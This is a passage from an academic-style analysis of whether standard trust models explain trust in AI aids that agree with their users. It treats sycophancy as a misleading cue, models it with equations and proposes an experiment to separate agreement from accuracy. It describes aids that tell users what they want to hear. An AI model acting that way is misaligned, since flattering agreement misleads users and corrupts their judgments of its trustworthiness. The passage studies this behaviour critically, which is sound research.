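| Collaboration | Makes clear who does what, taking account of learned preferences | Probably high |
| Contextualisation | Monitors its surroundings, including feedback from the person | High if it treats the user's opinion as feedback |
| Prioritisation | Puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own | Low |

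Some of these criteria could reward a machine for agreeing with its user, because agreeing is a way of adapting. Prioritising shared goals keeps responsivity from becoming compliance. Chiou and Lee give a commander's goals as an example of shared goals, so a responsive machine would sometimes have to act against an operator's wishes.

This is harder to apply to a chatbot used at home, where there is no commander and the user may be the only person whose goals count. One solution is to treat the user's initial purpose as the shared goal. If Maya asks an aid whether she treated Tom fairly, finding out is the shared goal, and it takes priority over her later wish to hear that she did. But somebody still has to decide which of her wishes was the real goal. Lee and See's definition of benevolence as aligned motives has the same problem.

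Responsivity is also not a fourth factor in the sense needed here, because one of its five criteria is ability, which is already a factor. It is better understood as a proposal for a different kind of trust model. Chiou and Lee describe the criteria as preliminary. They found 2,981 potentially relevant articles, chose 315 to read in full, and planned to test the finished measure on people.

### Agreement as a misleading cue

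The remaining answer is that agreement is a cue that distorts how people perceive all three factors. Both trust models allow for this because they distinguish the information people receive from the trust they form.

Lee and See describe three ways people process such information. In the analytic process, people reason about the evidence. In the analogical process, they put the trustee into a category, such as "qualified engineer", and trust it accordingly. The affective process is an emotional response to having expectations confirmed or violated. Lee and See argue that emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse, and that existing trust affects which information people notice and how they interpret it. Being agreed with is pleasant and confirms expectations, so it could raise trust before the user considers whether the answer is right. The user would then read the next answer more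 favourably.

In Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model, the accuracy of a judgment based on cues depends on whether the cues are relevant to the system's real qualities, whether they are available, and whether people detect them and give them the right weight. They use human-likeness as an example of a cue that may be irrelevant. Designers can make a system seem human whatever it can do, but people often trust human-like systems more.

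Users can easily see when a reply agrees with them, but that agreement may not be a relevant cue to whether the aid is trustworthy. Lee and See quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smells and the colour of the fire. These were good cues because the state of the boiler produced them. When an aid seeks agreement, the user's own opinion produces the cue. Seeing how the aid answers someone with the opposite opinion would expose this tendency, but the user usually can't see that answer.

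People may also give agreement too much weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research showing that non-experts rely more on a few personal experiences with a system than on the results of large-scale testing. A few pleasant conversations could therefore outweigh a published sycophancy score. Schlicker and colleagues also describe a first-error effect, in which errors at the start of an interaction damage trust more than later ones. An aid that agrees with a user from the start is unlikely to make an early error that the user can recognise.

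Other people's opinions are cues too, and agreement-seeking can make them unreliable. Schlicker and colleagues point out that each person's assessment of a system becomes evidence for the next person. Suppose Maya and Tom, who are still quarrelling, both tell a friend that the aid is fair. Praise from both sides of a dispute is normally good evidence that a judge is impartial, but here it only means that the aid agreed with each of them.

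Liao and Sundar discuss agreement as a cue but do not treat it as always misleading. They cite Lu and Yin's finding that people take agreement as a sign of ability, and argue that this rule of thumb may be acceptable for experts but unfounded for novices. They also suggest that developers should favour cues that take real investment to present convincingly. The idea comes from evolutionary theory, which holds that a signal is more reliable if it takes more resources than a dishonest signaller can spare.

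Agreement is a weak cue by this standard because it is easy to give. Disagreement about something important could be riskier for a developer, since Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the more independent version of their model. That risk makes such disagreement better evidence of good faith, though an aid can disagree about minor points with little risk.

Du and colleagues' model also treats sycophancy as a cue. Users may accept it quickly because it fits what they already believe, or examine it and become suspicious if it conflicts with their experience. Du and colleagues propose that an aid can reduce the harm by asking questions such as "What makes you confident about that conclusion?" after agreeing. They have not yet tested this.

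Unlike a simple new factor, the cue account can explain why agreement has opposite effects in different conditions. In Sun and Wang's experiment, adapting to the user's stance made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and a complimentary one seem less so. People interpret a cue in the light of other cues, so its effect can change direction, whereas a simple factor would always raise trust or always lower it.

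Ines is a difficult case for this account. A client who knows her well perceives her ability, kindness and honesty accurately, so nothing is distorted, but the client may still not want to rely on her. Schlicker and colleagues have a possible reply. They compare a person's standards to a list of requirements, on which the person ticks what a system meets, crosses out what it doesn't and leaves the rest blank. "Tells me when I'm wrong" could be one of the requirements, and Ines's agreement would then be a cue that she fails it. This explains the client's reluctance, but it also adds independence to what makes someone trustworthy.

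The two accounts are therefore compatible. Agreement can affect how people see an aid's ability, benevolence and integrity, and can also be a cue to a fourth quality, its independence.

### The rival models as equations

The disagreement becomes clearer when the models are written as equations. Let *A*, *B* and *I* be a user's ratings of an aid's ability, benevolence and integrity, and let *P* be the user's general propensity to trust. If these are enough, then

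trust = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* + *w*₃*I* + *w*₄*P*

where each *w* is the weight people give to that factor. Agreement can still affect trust in this model, but only by changing the ratings. If *G* is how far the aid's answers follow the user's opinions, then

*A* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*G*

with similar equations for *B* and *I*. The number *a*₁ is positive if agreement makes the aid seem more able and negative if it makes the aid seem less able.

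A model with independence as a fourth factor adds a direct term. Let *J* be how independent the user thinks the aid's judgment is, so that a high *J* means the user doesn't think the aid simply agrees:

trust = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* + *w*₃*I* + *w*₄*P* + *w*₅*J*

If the missing factor belongs to the pair, the effect of *J* should depend on the user. Let *K* be how much the user wants an independent opinion:

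trust = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* + *w*₃*I* + *w*₄*P* + *w*₅*J* + *w*₆*JK*

Everett and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences. They report evidence that people sometimes prefer a less moral partner when it suits their purpose, such as when choosing a defence lawyer. Similarly, someone who wants an advocate may not mind an aid that lacks independence.

The weights from Mayer and Davis's survey of employees can show how researchers might detect the direct term. Suppose that agreement raises perceived ability by 0.3 points and perceived benevolence by 0.5, and lowers perceived integrity by 0.2. Without a direct term, the change in trust should be

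0.14 × 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10

If trust instead fell by 0.10 points, the three ratings would leave a difference of 0.20 unexplained, and lower perceived independence might account for it.

An unexplained difference doesn't prove a fourth factor exists. If perceived benevolence rose by 0.5 points but a poor questionnaire recorded only 0.3, the missing 0.2 would produce a false direct effect of 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.05. A halo effect would make the separate weights harder to estimate. The weights may also differ for chatbots. According to Everett and colleagues, one meta-analysis found that performance predicted trust in algorithms and automated vehicles better than it predicted trust in chatbots and social robots. Researchers would need to estimate new weights for the kind of aid they study.

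### An experiment to separate them

An experiment to distinguish these models would vary agreement, accuracy and praise independently. Agreement and accuracy are the hardest to separate, but Pescetelli and Yeung separated them by making the chance of agreement depend on whether the participant was right.

The same method would work with a chatbot. Suppose that participants answer yes-or-no questions and are right 70% of the time. If *x* is the chance that the aid agrees with a right answer and *y* the chance that it agrees with a wrong one, then

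agreement = 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*

accuracy = 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *y*)

Researchers can choose the agreement and accuracy they want and solve for *x* and *y*. The last column of the table shows how much more likely the aid is to answer correctly when the user is right than when the user is wrong. This measures how much the aid's answers depend on the user's opinion.

| Agreement | Accuracy | Agrees when user is right (*x*) | Agrees when user is wrong (*y*) | Dependence on the user's opinion |
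|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% | 43 points |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 83% | 62 points |
| 60% | 80% | 79% | 17% | −5 points |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% | 14 points |

At each level of accuracy, the aid that agrees more also depends more on the user's opinion. Comparing aids with the same accuracy would therefore separate the effect of agreement-seeking from that of accuracy. Each of the four aids would come in a version that praises the user and a version that doesn't.

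A ninth, neutral aid would give the relevant information without a verdict. Comparing the other aids with it would show whether agreement raises trust or disagreement lowers it, which Cheng and colleagues could not tell from their live experiment. People can read neutral replies as approval, so this aid should state that it is not taking a side.

To test whether the effect depends on the user, researchers could ask half of the participants to find the right answer and the other half to prepare the best case for their own answer. All participants would rate their general propensity to trust before talking to the aid. Afterwards, they would rate the aid's ability, benevolence, integrity and independence separately, along with their trust in it. They would then choose whether to rely on the aid for further questions, with money at stake, and would learn the correct answers only at the end.

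| Answer | What the results should show |
|---|---|
| The three factors are enough | Ratings of independence do not help predict trust once researchers account for the other ratings |
| Independence is a fourth factor | Ratings of independence help predict trust, whichever task people have |
| The factor belongs to the pair | Ratings of independence matter more to people who are looking for the right answer |
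| Agreement is a misleading cue | Aids that agree more seem more able, kind or honest than equally accurate aids that agree less |

The cue account could be true alongside any of the others, because it concerns how people form their ratings and not how the ratings combine.

At the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the more and less agreeable aids. It would need about four times as many to have the same chance of detecting that the task changes this difference by 0.2 standard deviations.

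Even then, researchers would randomly assign only the aids. Participants would form their own views of how independent each aid was, and those who saw an aid as independent might also differ in other ways that affect trust. A second stage could address this by showing a random half of participants how the same aid answered their questions for a user who held the opposite opinion.

Participants might take this as evidence that the aid was dishonest, and so see it as having less integrity as well as less independence. Researchers could reduce this risk by using a human adviser like Ines and explaining that she sincerely changes her mind. If people then rated her just as able, kind and honest as before but trusted her less, the three factors would not be enough to explain trust.
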